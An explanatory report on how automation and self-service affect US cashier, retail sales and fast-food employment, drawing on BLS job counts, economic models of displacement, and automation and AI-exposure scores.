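# Automation and low-skill service jobs in the United States: fast food, retail and sales

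## Low-skill service work and how automation changes it

About eleven million people in the United States work as retail salespersons, fast-food and counter workers, or cashiers. These jobs need no degree and little training, and their pay is correspondingly low. The median cashier earned $14.99 an hour in 2024, according to O*NET OnLine, an occupational database sponsored by the Department of Labor. For a century, employers have found ways to do some of this work without employees, from open shelves to self-checkout lanes, ordering kiosks and software that takes spoken orders. The number of cashier and retail sales jobs has fallen, while the number of fast-food jobs has held up. Automation, the use of machines or software to do tasks that workers did before, is a plausible cause of the decline. But it can shrink a workforce, leave it the same size or enlarge it, depending on which tasks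 are automated and how customers respond if prices fall.

### What makes a job low-skill

"Low-skill" refers to what an employer asks for at hiring. *Measures of education and training* explains how the federal Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) grades occupations on three scales: the education most workers need to enter, the related experience employers expect, and the on-the-job training needed to become competent. A low-skill job is one that usually requires no formal credential and only short-term training, which BLS defines as a month or less.

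Fast-food workers, retail salespersons and cashiers all fit the low-skill label. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) lists the first two among the jobs that typically need no educational credential in *Typical education needed for entry into the largest growing occupations 2014–24*. For cashiers, the BLS page *Cashiers* gives more direct evidence from a survey of job requirements. In 2025, 90.2% of cashiers held jobs with no minimum education requirement, 3.5% needed earlier work experience, and practically all needed some on-the-job training. Selling takes a little longer to learn than the label might suggest. BLS found that in 2024 about 77% of retail salespersons needed more than a four-hour demonstration but no more than a month of preparation.

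"Low-skill" describes the job rather than the worker. Workers may have more or less education than their occupation typically requires, as BLS points out in *Education and training data*, so a count of low-skill jobs is not a count of people without schooling. For example, a graduate who works a cash register has a low-skill job. This matters for retraining because workers displaced by machines have different levels of education.

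A job with an easy hiring process can still be hard to do. The National Fund, in *There's No Such Thing as a "Low-Skill Worker"*, gives the example of a line cook on a busy night, who needs concentration, coordination and timing. Quartz's *There is no such thing as a low skilled worker* adds that people get better at such jobs with practice and that some find they cannot do them at all. It cites economists who prefer the term "skilled through alternative routes". Route Fifty's *There's No Such Thing as a Low-Skill Worker* (2021) is harsher and treats "low-skill" as partly a euphemism, "a proxy for social capital and compensation".

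The official data support these advocates' arguments only up to a point. In a Bureau of Labor Statistics survey, 91.3% of cashiers and 82.8% of food preparation and serving workers need no more than basic people skills. But the survey measures what average performance requires, and "basic" is defined by what most adults can already do. Most adults can follow a mumbled question, notice that a customer is about to lose their temper, and pick a bruised peach out of a bag without crushing the others. The entry bar is low because employers need not pay for these abilities or wait for anyone to acquire them. That does not mean engineers can build machines with them cheaply, so a job's tasks are a better guide to automation than its hiring requirements.

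### The tasks inside the three jobs

Economists who study automation usually treat a job as a bundle of tasks. Routine tasks follow explicit rules and can be mental, like taking payment, or manual, like packing. Other manual tasks require workers to adapt to the situation, and interpersonal tasks require them to understand and respond to another person. The table sorts some of the tasks listed in O*NET into these categories, which involves judgment.

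| Job | Routine | Other manual | Interpersonal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cashier | Price goods, take payment, give change, count the drawer, bag | Clean the checkout area, reshelve returned items | Greet customers, answer questions, resolve complaints |
| Fast-food and counter worker | Record orders, compute bills, take payment, fill drinks, wrap food | Cook simple food, mop, clear tables, scrub equipment | Deal with comments and complaints, train new staff |
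| Retail salesperson | Compute prices, process payment, ticket goods, record sales | Arrange displays, clean shelves, help customers try on clothes | Find out what a customer wants, recommend, demonstrate, persuade |

Of the 28 tasks that O*NET OnLine lists for cashiers, roughly half concern money, prices or records. Cash registers and scanners made these tasks quicker, and a self-checkout machine can handle them with the customer's help. Still, 96% of the respondents for the occupation reported constant contact with others. Some tasks are only partly routine. A return, for example, follows set rules when the customer has the receipt but may require the cashier's judgment when the receipt is lost.

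Fast-food counter work has a different mix of tasks. In O*NET OnLine's *Fast Food and Counter Workers*, accepting payment and serving customers are the most important core tasks, each scoring 85 out of 100, while cleaning scores 79 and preparing food 77. About 54% of respondents said repeating the same tasks was extremely important to the job, twice the share among cashiers, and 78% said they dealt with unpleasant or angry people every day. Retail sales involves the most interpersonal work. O*NET OnLine lists persuasion and negotiation among the job's useful skills, and its tasks include estimating trade-in allowances and selling service contracts.

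A list of a job's tasks does not show how long each one takes, so a machine that takes over half of them may save far more or far less than half the hours. Staffing also depends on whether fewer workers can do the remaining tasks. A supermarket with fifteen cashiers can hand payment to machines and divide the remaining work among ten people, but a corner shop with one person on shift still needs that person to stock the shelves and watch the door.

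The range of tasks that count as routine has also widened. Conventional software follows instructions written in advance, so it suits tasks that somebody can spell out. Machine learning instead infers patterns from examples, as Deming, Ong and Summers (2024) explain in *Technological Disruption in the US Labor Market*. Taking a spoken order over engine noise was once clearly non-routine because nobody could write down the rules for it, but a system that learns from recordings does not need written rules.

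### Three effects on employment

When a machine takes over a task, the demand for labor to do that task falls, which economists call the displacement effect. Automation can also raise the demand for labor through the productivity effect. If the machine makes production cheaper and the seller lowers the price, customers buy more, and the extra sales require workers for the tasks the machine does not do. Customers may also spend their savings on other things, which supports jobs elsewhere. Finally, technology can create new tasks for people, such as attending a bank of self-checkout machines or assembling online orders. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, call this the reinstatement effect, and in their model new tasks always raise the demand for labor.

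Their analysis of American industries attributes the slower growth of employment over the preceding three decades to faster displacement, weaker reinstatement and slow productivity growth. They found that displacement accelerated especially in manufacturing, so the result does not necessarily apply to shops and restaurants.

A hypothetical example shows how the first two effects combine. Suppose a grocery chain installs machines that cut the labor in each transaction by 30%. If labor makes up 10% of the price, the machines cost nothing to run, and the chain passes the whole saving on to customers, the price falls by 3%. If the elasticity of demand (the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1%) is 1, sales rise by about 3%. Each sale now takes 70% of the old labor, so employment falls to 0.70 × 1.03, or about 72%, of its old level. The productivity effect offsets about two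 of the 30 percentage points of employment lost.

In general, if labor per transaction falls by a fraction *d*, labor's share of the price is *s* and the elasticity is *e*, employment ends up at about (1 − *d*) × (1 + *e* × *s* × *d*) of where it began. The same 30% cut gives quite different results as the other two numbers change:

| Illustrative case | Price | Sales | Employment (old level = 1) |
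|---|---|---|---|
| Labor 10% of price, elasticity 1 | −3% | +3% | 0.72 |
| Labor 30% of price, elasticity 1 | −9% | +9% | 0.76 |
| Labor 10% of price, elasticity 3 | −3% | +9% | 0.76 |
| Labor 30% of price, elasticity 3 | −9% | +27% | 0.89 |

The elasticity would have to be about 14 for employment to hold steady in the first case, which is implausible for groceries as a whole. Where labor is 30% of the price, as it might be in a restaurant, an elasticity just under 5 would be enough. A single store can face a very high elasticity because it draws customers from its rivals, but the rivals then lose sales and probably staff.

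Farming is the standard example of low elasticity. More than 40% of American workers were farmers or farm laborers in 1880. By 1970, about 3% worked in agriculture, even though output had kept rising. Deming and colleagues argue that people need only so much food, so the share of income spent on it fell as it became cheaper to produce. They expect education and health care to differ because people want more of both as they grow richer.

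### So-so technology and self-service

The example assumed that the machines were free, which overstates their benefit. If buying and maintaining them used up two-thirds of the wage saving, the price would fall by only 1% and employment would settle at about 71% of its old level. Many jobs would be lost and almost nobody would be better off. Acemoglu and Restrepo call this kind of automation, which replaces workers but raises productivity little, "so-so technology". A much more productive machine may replace workers in just as many tasks, but it also lowers prices much more, which supports other work.

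Automated checkout is one of their examples. A reasonable objection is that kiosks must raise productivity somewhat, "or firms would presumably stick with human workers", as an MIT task force put it, quoted in Brookings' *Black Friday shopping season sheds light on self-checkout*. The task force still judged the ratio of displacement to productivity growth less favorable than for an innovation like electric lighting. Also, a store's decision to buy the machine shows only that the store expected to save money, and part of that saving can come from having somebody else do the work.

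Self-service machines let customers do tasks that employees did before. Moradi, Levy and Cheyre (2025) argue in *Pseudo-Automation* that this is not really automation. At a typical self-checkout, a person still has to find the barcode, scan it and bag the item. Because that person is now an unpaid and untrained customer, the machine checks weights in the bagging area and blocks some steps until an employee approves them. By contrast, checkouts at the clothing chain Uniqlo automate the scanning itself by reading radio tags on the garments.

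Retailers shifted work to customers long before computers. In the nineteenth century, a shopper typically handed a list to a clerk, who measured and packaged the goods. In 1916, Clarence Saunders opened the first Piggly Wiggly, where customers took pre-packaged goods from open shelves themselves. Moradi and colleagues recount that packaging, barcodes and scanners later helped make self-service the normal way to shop. Major American retailers piloted self-checkout in the 1990s.

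Self-service can raise measured labor productivity without saving time, because the usual measure, output per hour worked, leaves out the customer's time. If a cashier scans a basket in two minutes and a shopper takes four, a store that switches will record higher productivity even though each basket takes more human time. Whether shoppers are worse off depends on how much waiting in line they avoid, and some prefer to scan items themselves. For cashiers, the distinction between automation and self-service matters less, since either can reduce their scheduled hours. The remaining work also shifts toward watching and helping several customers at once.

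### Why low-paid service jobs grew before 2010

For about three decades, employment grew at the top and bottom of the wage scale and declined in the middle, a pattern economists call job polarization. The lowest-paid jobs grew even though one might expect the automation of routine work to reduce them first.

The economists David Autor and David Dorn gave the best-known explanation in 2013. Computers became cheap and were good at the routine tasks that filled middle-paid jobs in offices and factories, such as bookkeeping, filing and repetitive assembly. They could not clean a hotel room, cook a meal or look after a child. As routine jobs disappeared, workers without degrees moved into these services. Service employment could grow because customers did not replace haircuts or meals out with manufactured goods when those goods became cheaper, so demand for services held up. Autor and Dorn tested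 this explanation by comparing local labor markets across the country. Areas that began with more routine work adopted computers faster and saw more low-skilled workers move into service jobs.

In their sense, "service occupations" include food preparation, cleaning, personal care and security, but exclude sales. The group whose growth the theory explains therefore includes fast-food workers but not cashiers or retail salespersons. A cashier's core tasks also look more like a bookkeeper's than a cook's. This gives some reason to expect employment in the two kinds of job to diverge, even though both are low-paid and easy to enter.

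Deming and colleagues find strong job polarization from 2000 to 2010, much less from 2010 to 2016, and none after that. Growth in service jobs stalled in the early 2010s. They attribute this mainly to rising wages in low-paid work and a tight labor market, and consider technology at most an indirect cause.

### How researchers separate machines from other causes

If a chain employs fewer people after installing kiosks, the kiosks may not be the cause, because the chain may also have faced higher wages, new competitors or a recession. Researchers can address this problem with a natural experiment, which compares places or firms affected by a change with similar ones that were not. The usual method is difference-in-differences. In a hypothetical example, restaurant jobs fall by 5% in a state where kiosks arrive and by 2% in a neighboring state without them, so the estimated effect of the kiosks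 is a drop of 3 percentage points. This estimate is valid only if employment in both states would have followed the same trend without the kiosks. Researchers can't observe that, so they check whether the two states followed similar trends in the years before the kiosks arrived.

Randomized trials don't require this assumption because researchers assign people by lottery to a program or a comparison group. With enough participants, the groups differ, on average, only in whether they get the program. Trials suit training courses and software tools better than whole industries, and they can miss effects on people outside the study. For example, a graduate of a training course may get a job that another applicant would have had. Comparisons between stores can miss similar effects, since a restaurant that adds staff after installing kiosks may have taken its new customers from a nearby competitor.

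## Job counts: which occupations are largest and which have shrunk

Retail sales, fast-food counter work and cashiering accounted for 10.8 million jobs in May 2025, about 7% of the national total. The count comes from Occupational Employment and Wage Statistics (OEWS), a survey in which the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) asks employers how many people they have in each occupation and what they pay them. The table lists the six largest low-skill occupations, with figures from the BLS's *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026).

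| Occupation | Jobs, May 2025 | Mean annual pay | Median hourly pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home health and personal care aides | 4,305,810 | $36,120 | $17.21 |
| Retail salespersons | 3,897,860 | $37,310 | $17.03 |
| Fast-food and counter workers | 3,854,050 | $32,150 | $15.00 |
| Cashiers | 3,089,410 | $33,180 | $15.81 |
| Hand laborers and freight, stock and material movers | 2,950,280 | $42,260 | $19.35 |
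| Stockers and order fillers | 2,833,810 | $39,540 | $17.95 |
| All occupations | 155,495,730 | $69,770 | $24.51 |

Care aides are a borderline case of low-skill work because many employers ask for a high school diploma. The other five occupations fit the definition more clearly.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) calculates annual pay by multiplying the mean hourly wage by 2,080 hours, a full-time year, but many people in these jobs work far fewer hours. Retail employees averaged 30.2 hours a week in October 2026, according to BLS's *Retail Trade*. A cashier who worked those hours all year at the mean wage of $15.95 an hour would earn about $25,000 rather than $33,180.

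The occupations do not exactly match industries. About 83% of cashiers work for retailers, and the rest work in places like restaurants and cinemas. "Fast-food and counter workers" covers people who serve at the counter, including in coffee shops and cafeterias. It excludes the 641,070 fast-food cooks, whom OEWS counts separately.

### Changes from 2015 to 2025

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Retail salespersons and cashiers were occupations with highest employment in May 2015* (2016) gives the same survey's figures from ten years earlier.

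| Occupation | May 2015 | May 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retail salespersons | 4,612,510 | 3,897,860 | −15% |
| Cashiers | 3,478,420 | 3,089,410 | −11% |
| Waiters and waitresses | 2,505,630 | 2,270,910 | −9% |
| Customer service representatives | 2,595,990 | 2,595,750 | 0% |
| Hand laborers and material movers | 2,487,680 | 2,950,280 | +19% |
| Stockers and order fillers | 1,934,060 | 2,833,810 | +47% |

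Retail sales jobs fell by about 715,000 and cashier jobs by about 389,000 over the decade, while total employment grew by about 13%. If both occupations had grown at that rate, there would have been about 2 million more of these jobs in 2025.

Stockers and hand laborers gained about 1.36 million jobs, more than salespersons and cashiers lost. Their jobs are about as easy to enter as sales and cashier jobs and pay somewhat better. Many stockers work in the same stores as cashiers, but about a third work outside retail, for instance in warehouses. Low-skill work did not shrink overall, and much of its growth was in moving goods. The counts do not show whether former salespersons and cashiers took the new jobs.

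OEWS is better at describing a single year than at tracking change. The May 2025 estimates draw on six rounds of responses going back to November 2022, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics fills in for nonrespondents with data from similar establishments. A supermarket that cut half its cashiers in early 2025 might therefore still appear with the staffing it reported in 2023. This matters little when measuring a decline of hundreds of thousands over ten years, but it makes small annual changes hard to interpret. For example, the count of retail salespersons was 3.8 million in May 2024 and slightly higher a year later. The long decline may have paused, or the difference may be partly noise.

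The number of cashiers can fall without layoffs if retailers don't replace some of the people who leave. It fell by a little over 1% a year on average, and retail turnover is much higher than that. In the three months from July to September 2026, retailers recorded about 2.1 million separations (people quitting, losing their jobs or leaving for other reasons), equal to about 14% of the workforce.

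### Did fast-food jobs grow?

Fast-food workers are missing from the second table because the two surveys define the occupation differently. In 2015, BLS counted 3,216,460 "combined food preparation and serving workers, including fast food" and had a separate code for counter attendants in cafeterias, coffee shops and concession stands. The 2018 revision of the federal job classification merged the two codes into "fast food and counter workers", which had 3,854,050 jobs in 2025.

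The figures suggest growth of 20% if counter attendants are left out of the 2015 count. There were roughly half a million of them in the mid-2010s, and adding them brings the 2015 figure to about 3.7 million and reduces the growth to about 4%. Growth would be zero if there had been about 640,000 counter attendants in 2015. Fast-food jobs therefore appear to have held up in number, but they probably grew more slowly than employment as a whole.

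Restaurants with table service look weaker, since the number of waiters and waitresses fell by 9%. This may be because customers moved from tables to counters, drive-throughs and delivery. That shift would support fast-food employment whether or not restaurants were installing kiosks.

The same change of codes prevents a simple ten-year comparison for care aides, because BLS counted home health aides and personal care aides separately in 2015. The number of care aides grew from 4.0 million in May 2024 to 4.3 million in May 2025.

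### What household surveys show

The other main source of job counts is household surveys, which ask people about their own work. Deming and colleagues used them to track the share of workers aged 18 to 64 in retail sales occupations. The share held steady at about 7.5% from 2003 to 2013, then fell to 5.7% by 2023. They estimated that these occupations lost 850,000 jobs in that decade, while the economy added more than 19 million. The decline began before the pandemic and sped up in the last few years of the period.

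The reported 25% decline in retail sales jobs is a fall in their share of employment, from 7.5% to 5.7%, not in the number of jobs. Total jobs grew by 14.5% over the decade, so these shares imply that the number of retail sales jobs fell by about 13%, or nearly 1.3 million. The reported loss is 850,000, so the shares and the job loss probably come from different counts.

A narrower household count shows a percentage decline similar to that in OEWS. Data USA's *Retail salespersons*, a profile on a website that presents government statistics, reports 3,334,335 retail salespersons in 2014 and 2,907,001 in 2024, a decline of 12.8%. (The profile labels this "average annual growth", but it is the change over the whole ten years.) The OEWS count fell 15% from 2015 to 2025. The totals differ more, with OEWS finding about a million more retail salespersons than the household count does.

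Several differences between the surveys contribute to these gaps:

- **Jobs or people.** Employer surveys count jobs, so a person who works at two shops counts twice. Household surveys count each person once. In October 2026, 9.0 million people, or 5.5% of all workers, held more than one job, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026).
- **The self-employed.** OEWS leaves out most self-employed people, while household surveys include them. A market trader who sells jewelry may appear in one and not the other.
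- **Who names the job.** In OEWS, the employer's records determine the occupation. In a household survey, it depends on how someone describes their work. Someone who stocks shelves in the morning and serves customers in the afternoon might be a retail salesperson in one survey and a stocker in the other.
- **Age.** Deming and colleagues included only people aged 18 to 64, which leaves out 16- and 17-year-olds and people who work past 64. OEWS has no age limit.

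The age limit may help explain an apparent conflict over food service. Deming and colleagues found that service jobs stalled in all five of the groups they studied, including food service. Every group except health support, which includes home health aides, ended up close to its level of twenty years earlier. Food service employment dropped in 2020 and had only partly recovered by 2024. In OEWS, by contrast, the whole food preparation and serving group grew by 9% between 2015 and 2025. Fast food relies heavily on teenagers and people with second jobs, whom the household figures tend to miss. This is unlikely to explain the whole difference, and the two comparisons also cover different years.

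Both kinds of survey show that retail sales jobs have declined substantially. They are less clear about whether food service jobs have grown, and by how much.

### Telemarketers, sales representatives and customer service

Telemarketing jobs fell from more than 200,000 in the mid-2010s to 58,430 in May 2025, when the mean annual wage was $37,370. This is by far the largest percentage decline of any occupation discussed here, though cashiers lost more jobs. Automated calling could have contributed, but so could call-blocking phones, stricter rules on unwanted calls and call centers abroad.

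Sales representatives in wholesale and manufacturing, who sell to businesses rather than to shoppers, had 1,522,990 jobs and a mean wage of $89,490, more than twice that of retail salespersons. Those selling technical and scientific products averaged $119,730. Most sales occupations typically require a high school diploma or no credential at all, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, with exceptions such as sales engineers. A low educational requirement therefore does not always mean low pay, and some retail workers could in principle move up within sales without going back to school, though these figures do not show how many do.

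Customer service representatives answer questions, take orders and deal with complaints, often by phone or online chat. Their numbers rose after 2015 and then fell, so the 2015 and 2025 counts differ by only 240. In the year to May 2025, the occupation lost 130,180 jobs, nearly 5% of the total.

That loss has attracted attention because software can now handle many of these conversations. Bloomberg Tax's *US Is Starting to See Heavy Job Losses in Roles Exposed to AI* (2026) looked at 18 occupations, with about 10 million jobs, that BLS had flagged as exposed to AI. Employment in the group fell by 0.2% in the year to May 2025, while overall employment grew by 0.8%. The largest losses were among customer service representatives and certain types of secretaries and salespeople. The group also includes medical secretaries, whose numbers are growing fast, so employment in the other occupations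 combined must have fallen by more than 0.2%.

A gap of one percentage point in one year is weak evidence about AI. BLS put these occupations on its list because it already expected AI to affect them, and some might have declined even without AI. Companies have also been moving customer service work to other countries for decades, and OEWS counts fall whether a job moves abroad or is automated.

### The latest payroll figures

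OEWS estimates take about a year to appear. BLS also publishes a more current monthly payroll survey, but it classifies jobs by industry rather than occupation. According to BLS, retail trade had 15,501,300 jobs in October 2026, up 0.4% from 15,438,000 a year earlier. Retailers cut about 6,000 jobs in November, which is also a small change relative to the total (Rainey, 2026, *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*).

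Department stores added 35,900 jobs in the year to October, despite years of struggling against online competition. Food and beverage retailers, mostly supermarkets, lost 22,600. Supermarkets use self-checkout heavily, but a 0.7% decline in a year could have many causes.

Total retail employment can also hold steady while the number of cashiers falls. Cashiers and retail salespersons make up only about two-fifths of retail employment, and a supermarket that replaces ten cashiers with ten people picking online orders employs as many people as before.

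The broadest monthly series for restaurants covers all food services and drinking places, including bars and restaurants with table service. These businesses had 12,361,800 jobs in March 2026, according to *All Employees, Food Services and Drinking Places* in FRED, the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's database. The annual average rose from 11.74 million in 2022 to 12.17 million in 2023, then by less than 0.5% in each of the next two years. Leisure and hospitality, a still broader category that includes hotels, lost 31,000 jobs in November 2026, Rainey reports.

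Limited-service restaurants, where customers order and pay before they eat, are the closest match to fast food. Their employment in California has been weaker than restaurant employment nationally. FRED's *All Employees* shows that it fell from 736,400 jobs in 2023 to 724,200 in 2024, then barely changed in 2025. California introduced a $20 minimum wage for large fast-food chains in April 2024, so its figures are a poor guide to the rest of the country.

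### Who holds these jobs

Women made up 48.7% of retail salespersons in 2024, according to Data USA, while cashiers are mostly women. Across all sales occupations, including well-paid ones like real estate and insurance, 9.16 million people worked full time as employees in early 2026, according to FRED's *Employed full time*. About 45% were women, based on the matching FRED series.

Roughly three in ten sales jobs appear to be part-time, based on the full-time figure and the 13.4 million sales jobs of all kinds counted by OEWS. This estimate is loose because it compares a count of people with a count of jobs. The true share is probably higher for cashiers and retail salespersons, since the better-paid sales jobs are mostly full-time. Part-time work matters for automation because a store can often save labor by cutting shifts, and a cashier whose week shrinks from 25 hours to 15 still counts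 as one job.

Fast-food counters employ many teenagers and students, often in their first job, while retail sales workers have a wider range of ages and include people who have spent most of their careers in shops. A 19-year-old who leaves a burger chain for college and a 55-year-old who loses a department store job can have the same effect on the job count, but they face very different prospects.

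Deming and colleagues report that fewer than a third of sales and administrative-support workers have completed four years of college, compared with about two-thirds of workers in management and business. Their sales and administrative-support group includes insurance agents and executive secretaries, so the share among cashiers is likely lower. Most of these workers would need a bachelor's degree before they could move into engineering. Few have a union to negotiate over new machines or retraining, since only 4% of retail employees were union members in 2025.

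### Why the counts do not identify a cause

BLS estimates imply that retail output was nearly 5% higher in 2025 than in 2021, while hours worked were 3% lower. Self-checkout could explain this, but so could a shift from stores to websites and warehouses.

Online shopping is the most obvious rival explanation. Its share of retail sales more than doubled, from 7% in 2015 to 15.6% in early 2024. Deming and colleagues think better technology in online retail is the likely reason for the decline in sales jobs, and the growth in related work fits their view. For example, the number of light-truck delivery drivers grew 29% between 2013 and 2023, twice as fast as overall employment. Online shopping depends on software and automated warehouses, so this explanation also partly involves automation. But when a store closes because customers shop online, self-checkout did not cause its cashiers to lose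 their jobs, and removing the machines from the remaining stores would not bring those jobs back.

The pandemic closed shops and restaurants, drove more people to shop online and gave some workers a reason to leave their jobs. The decline in retail sales jobs was already under way, but the pandemic may explain some of its later acceleration.

Employers may also have had trouble filling jobs. Between 2015 and 2025, mean pay rose by 58% for cashiers, 43% for registered nurses and 42% for retail salespersons, while consumer prices rose by about a third. A drop in demand for cashiers alone would be expected to make their pay lag behind other workers', so its faster growth suggests that a shortage of applicants was part of the reason the number of cashiers fell. Higher wages may in turn have made self-checkout more attractive. However, many states and cities raised their minimum wages during the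 same decade, which would have pushed up cashiers' pay even where applicants were plentiful.

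## Automation scores and government projections

Researchers have scored how much of each occupation's work machines could do, and BLS projects how many jobs each occupation will have in ten years. Some of these scores and projections are now old enough to compare with what happened.

### How Frey and Osborne scored occupations

The best-known automation scores come from *The Future of Employment* (2013), by the Oxford researchers Frey and Osborne. They estimated that 47% of American jobs were in occupations that computers and robots had a high chance of taking over, perhaps within a decade or two.

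Frey and Osborne started by identifying three things machines could not do, which they called "engineering bottlenecks": perceiving and handling irregular objects in cluttered places, thinking creatively, and using social intelligence for tasks such as persuasion, negotiation and care. They thought machines could already do almost any other task, given enough data to learn from.

Frey and Osborne read the O*NET descriptions of 70 occupations with a group of machine-learning researchers. They labeled an occupation 1 if they thought computer-controlled equipment could do all of its tasks and 0 if not. They chose occupations whose labels they felt sure about. Cashiers and fast-food cooks got a 1, and waiters got a 0.

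An algorithm extended these judgments to 702 occupations. It used nine O*NET ratings, such as finger dexterity, originality and persuasion, to represent the three bottlenecks, and learned from the 70 labeled occupations which combinations of ratings went with a label of 1. For each occupation it calculated a number *f*, which is higher the more the occupation resembles those labeled 1, and converted it into a probability with the formula P = 1 / (1 + e^(−*f*)). An *f* of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, and an *f* of about 3.5 gives 0.97, the score for cashiers. Telemarketers had the highest score, 0.99. Retail salespersons and fast-food workers both scored 0.92. Customer service representatives scored 0.55, in the medium-risk group (0.3 to 0.7).

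A score of 0.97 for cashiers is the estimated chance that machines could do the whole job at some unspecified date, not the share of cashiers who will lose their jobs. Frey and Osborne left out wages, the price of machines and regulation, and wrote that they made "no attempt to estimate how many jobs will actually be automated". Wages matter a lot in these jobs because a machine has to be cheap to undercut a worker who earns $15 an hour.

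To test the algorithm, the researchers trained it on half of the labeled occupations, checked it on the other half, and repeated this a hundred times. Given one occupation they had labeled automatable and one they had labeled not automatable, it scored the automatable one higher about 89% of the time. That is good performance, but it shows only that the algorithm can reproduce the researchers' opinions, including any mistaken opinion about cashiers.

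### Objections to scoring whole occupations

The algorithm sometimes contradicted the labels. The American Action Forum's *Understanding Job Loss Predictions From Artificial Intelligence* notes that waiters, labeled not automatable, scored 0.94, while surveyors, labeled automatable, scored 0.38. Frey and Osborne wanted the algorithm to correct mistaken labels, so they intended some disagreement. But either they were wrong about waiters, even though they had chosen occupations they felt sure of, or the nine ratings leave out something important about waiting tables, and the method can't determine which.

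The ratings also measure only obstacles to automation. An occupation can score high just because it needs little dexterity, originality or persuasion, even if no one has built a machine for it.

In 2016 the economists Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn raised the more basic objection that Frey and Osborne had treated everyone with the same job title as doing the same work, although a cashier in a supermarket and one in a corner shop may do quite different tasks. Using an international survey in which workers reported their own tasks, Arntz and her co-authors put about 9% of American jobs at high risk, because most people in supposedly automatable occupations also did things that are hard to automate, such as dealing with others face to face.

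The lower figure may understate the risk to checkout jobs. Self-checkout removes most of the conversation between cashiers and customers, so a store doesn't need a machine that can hold one. In a survey of tasks, however, that conversation makes the job look hard to automate.

### How the scores compare with later job counts

The OEWS job counts from 2015 and 2025 allow a rough check of Frey and Osborne's scores.

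| Occupation | Score | Change in jobs, 2015–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Telemarketers | 0.99 | Down more than 70% |
| Cashiers | 0.97 | −11% |
| Waiters and waitresses | 0.94 | −9% |
| Retail salespersons | 0.92 | −15% |
| Fast-food workers | 0.92 | About +4%, with counter attendants |
| Hand laborers and material movers | 0.85 | +19% |
| Stockers and order fillers | 0.64 | +47% |
| Customer service representatives | 0.55 | 0% |

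The scores predicted whether employment in an occupation would rise or fall better than they predicted the size of the change. The three highest-scoring occupations all lost jobs, and the three lowest-scoring ones did not. But telemarketers and cashiers had almost the same score and very different changes in employment over the decade, and hand laborer jobs grew faster than total employment despite a score well inside the high-risk range. Some of the job losses that matched the scores may have had other causes. Retail sales jobs probably fell largely because of online shopping, which has little to do with whether a machine can do a salesperson's tasks.

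*Rethinking Automation Risk* (Broady, Dunson and Barr, 2026), a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, compares Frey and Osborne's scores with changes in employment from 2019 to 2024. Broady's slides for the Chicago Fed give the results for 73 occupations.

| Risk group | Occupations | Average change in jobs | Largest fall | Largest gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 36 | −2.6% | Telemarketers, −51% | Models, +131% |
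| Moderate | 18 | −6.3% | Production workers' helpers, −45% | Personal financial advisors, +29% |
| Low | 19 | +1.9% | Surgical and physician assistants, −79% | Prosthodontists, +55% |

Low-risk occupations did best, as expected from the scores, but moderate-risk occupations did worse than high-risk ones. These averages count every occupation equally, whatever its size, so one outlier can shift them a lot. Excluding the occupation "models", the high-risk average would be about −6.4%, level with the moderate-risk group. Excluding surgical and physician assistants, the low-risk average would be about +6.4%. The 79% fall for surgical and physician assistants combines two different jobs and probably reflects a change in job codes. With both outliers removed, low-risk occupations look clearly better than the rest, but moderate-risk and high-risk occupations have about the same average.

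The test provides little evidence about retail and fast-food jobs. Broady and colleagues drew their occupations from lists of the 40 most and 40 least suited to Microsoft's Copilot chatbot, and their high-risk group does not include cashiers, retail salespersons or fast-food workers. The period studied also includes the pandemic, which hit in-person work hardest.

The same paper found that employment in the occupations most suited to Copilot grew by about 4% from 2019 to 2024, while employment in the least suited group fell by about 1%. However, employment in the most suited group peaked in 2023 and fell slightly in 2024, so the comparison may end too early to show an effect of chatbots.

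### The BLS categories of exposure to AI

In August 2026, BLS sorted every occupation it makes projections for into four categories of exposure to AI. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories* combines five sets of scores by outside researchers. Three of these are theoretical:

- Felten, Raj and Seamans asked survey respondents whether ten applications of AI were related to the abilities each occupation requires.
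- Eloundou and colleagues asked human experts and the language model GPT-4 whether a language model could cut the time a task takes by at least half.
- Eisfeldt and colleagues applied the same framework with an older model, GPT-3.5 Turbo.

The other two draw on records of AI use. Researchers at Anthropic matched requests to Claude with occupational tasks, and researchers at Microsoft did something similar with Copilot conversations.

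These scores use different scales, so BLS first turns each one into a percentile rank, the share of occupations with a strictly lower score. A rank of 0.80 means an occupation scored above 80% of the others. Where a source has no score for an occupation, BLS estimates the rank from the other sources and the occupation's broad group. It did this for 211 of 4,155 combinations of occupation and source.

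BLS then takes the median of the three theoretical ranks and the median of the two usage ranks. For example, an occupation with theoretical ranks of 0.70, 0.85 and 0.90 and usage ranks of 0.60 and 0.80 has a theoretical median of 0.85 and a usage median of 0.70, halfway between its two usage ranks. Finally, a clustering algorithm groups occupations with similar pairs of medians into low, moderate, high and very high exposure.

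TechInformed reports that customer service representatives are among the 206 occupations in the "very high" category, about a quarter of the total. Web developers are too, but BLS projects that their numbers will grow by nearly 4% by 2035 while customer service jobs shrink. BLS warns that exposure is not a forecast of job losses. A high rating does not show whether software helps workers or replaces them. Because the ranks are relative, some occupations would also land in the top category even if AI were useless.

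The usage records also don't show who is using the software. If a shop owner asks a chatbot to draft a reply to an angry customer, the request may count as use of AI in customer service work, even though no customer service representative was involved.

### Why chatbot scores rank sales above food preparation

Language models process and produce text, and sales jobs involve more use of language than dishwashing does. In the Copilot-based scores that Broady and colleagues reproduce, telemarketers score 0.40, restaurant hosts 0.37 and dishwashers 0.02. Counter and rental clerks, who take orders and payments much as cashiers do, score 0.36.

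Frey and Osborne often ranked these jobs the other way around. They gave food preparation workers a score of 0.87 and customer service representatives 0.55, because they thought conversation that required social intelligence would be hard to automate. That was reasonable in 2013, but chatbots have since become good at conversation, while handling food in a cramped kitchen still requires a physical machine. The newer scores rank sales higher because they cover a different technology, not because shop jobs have become simpler.

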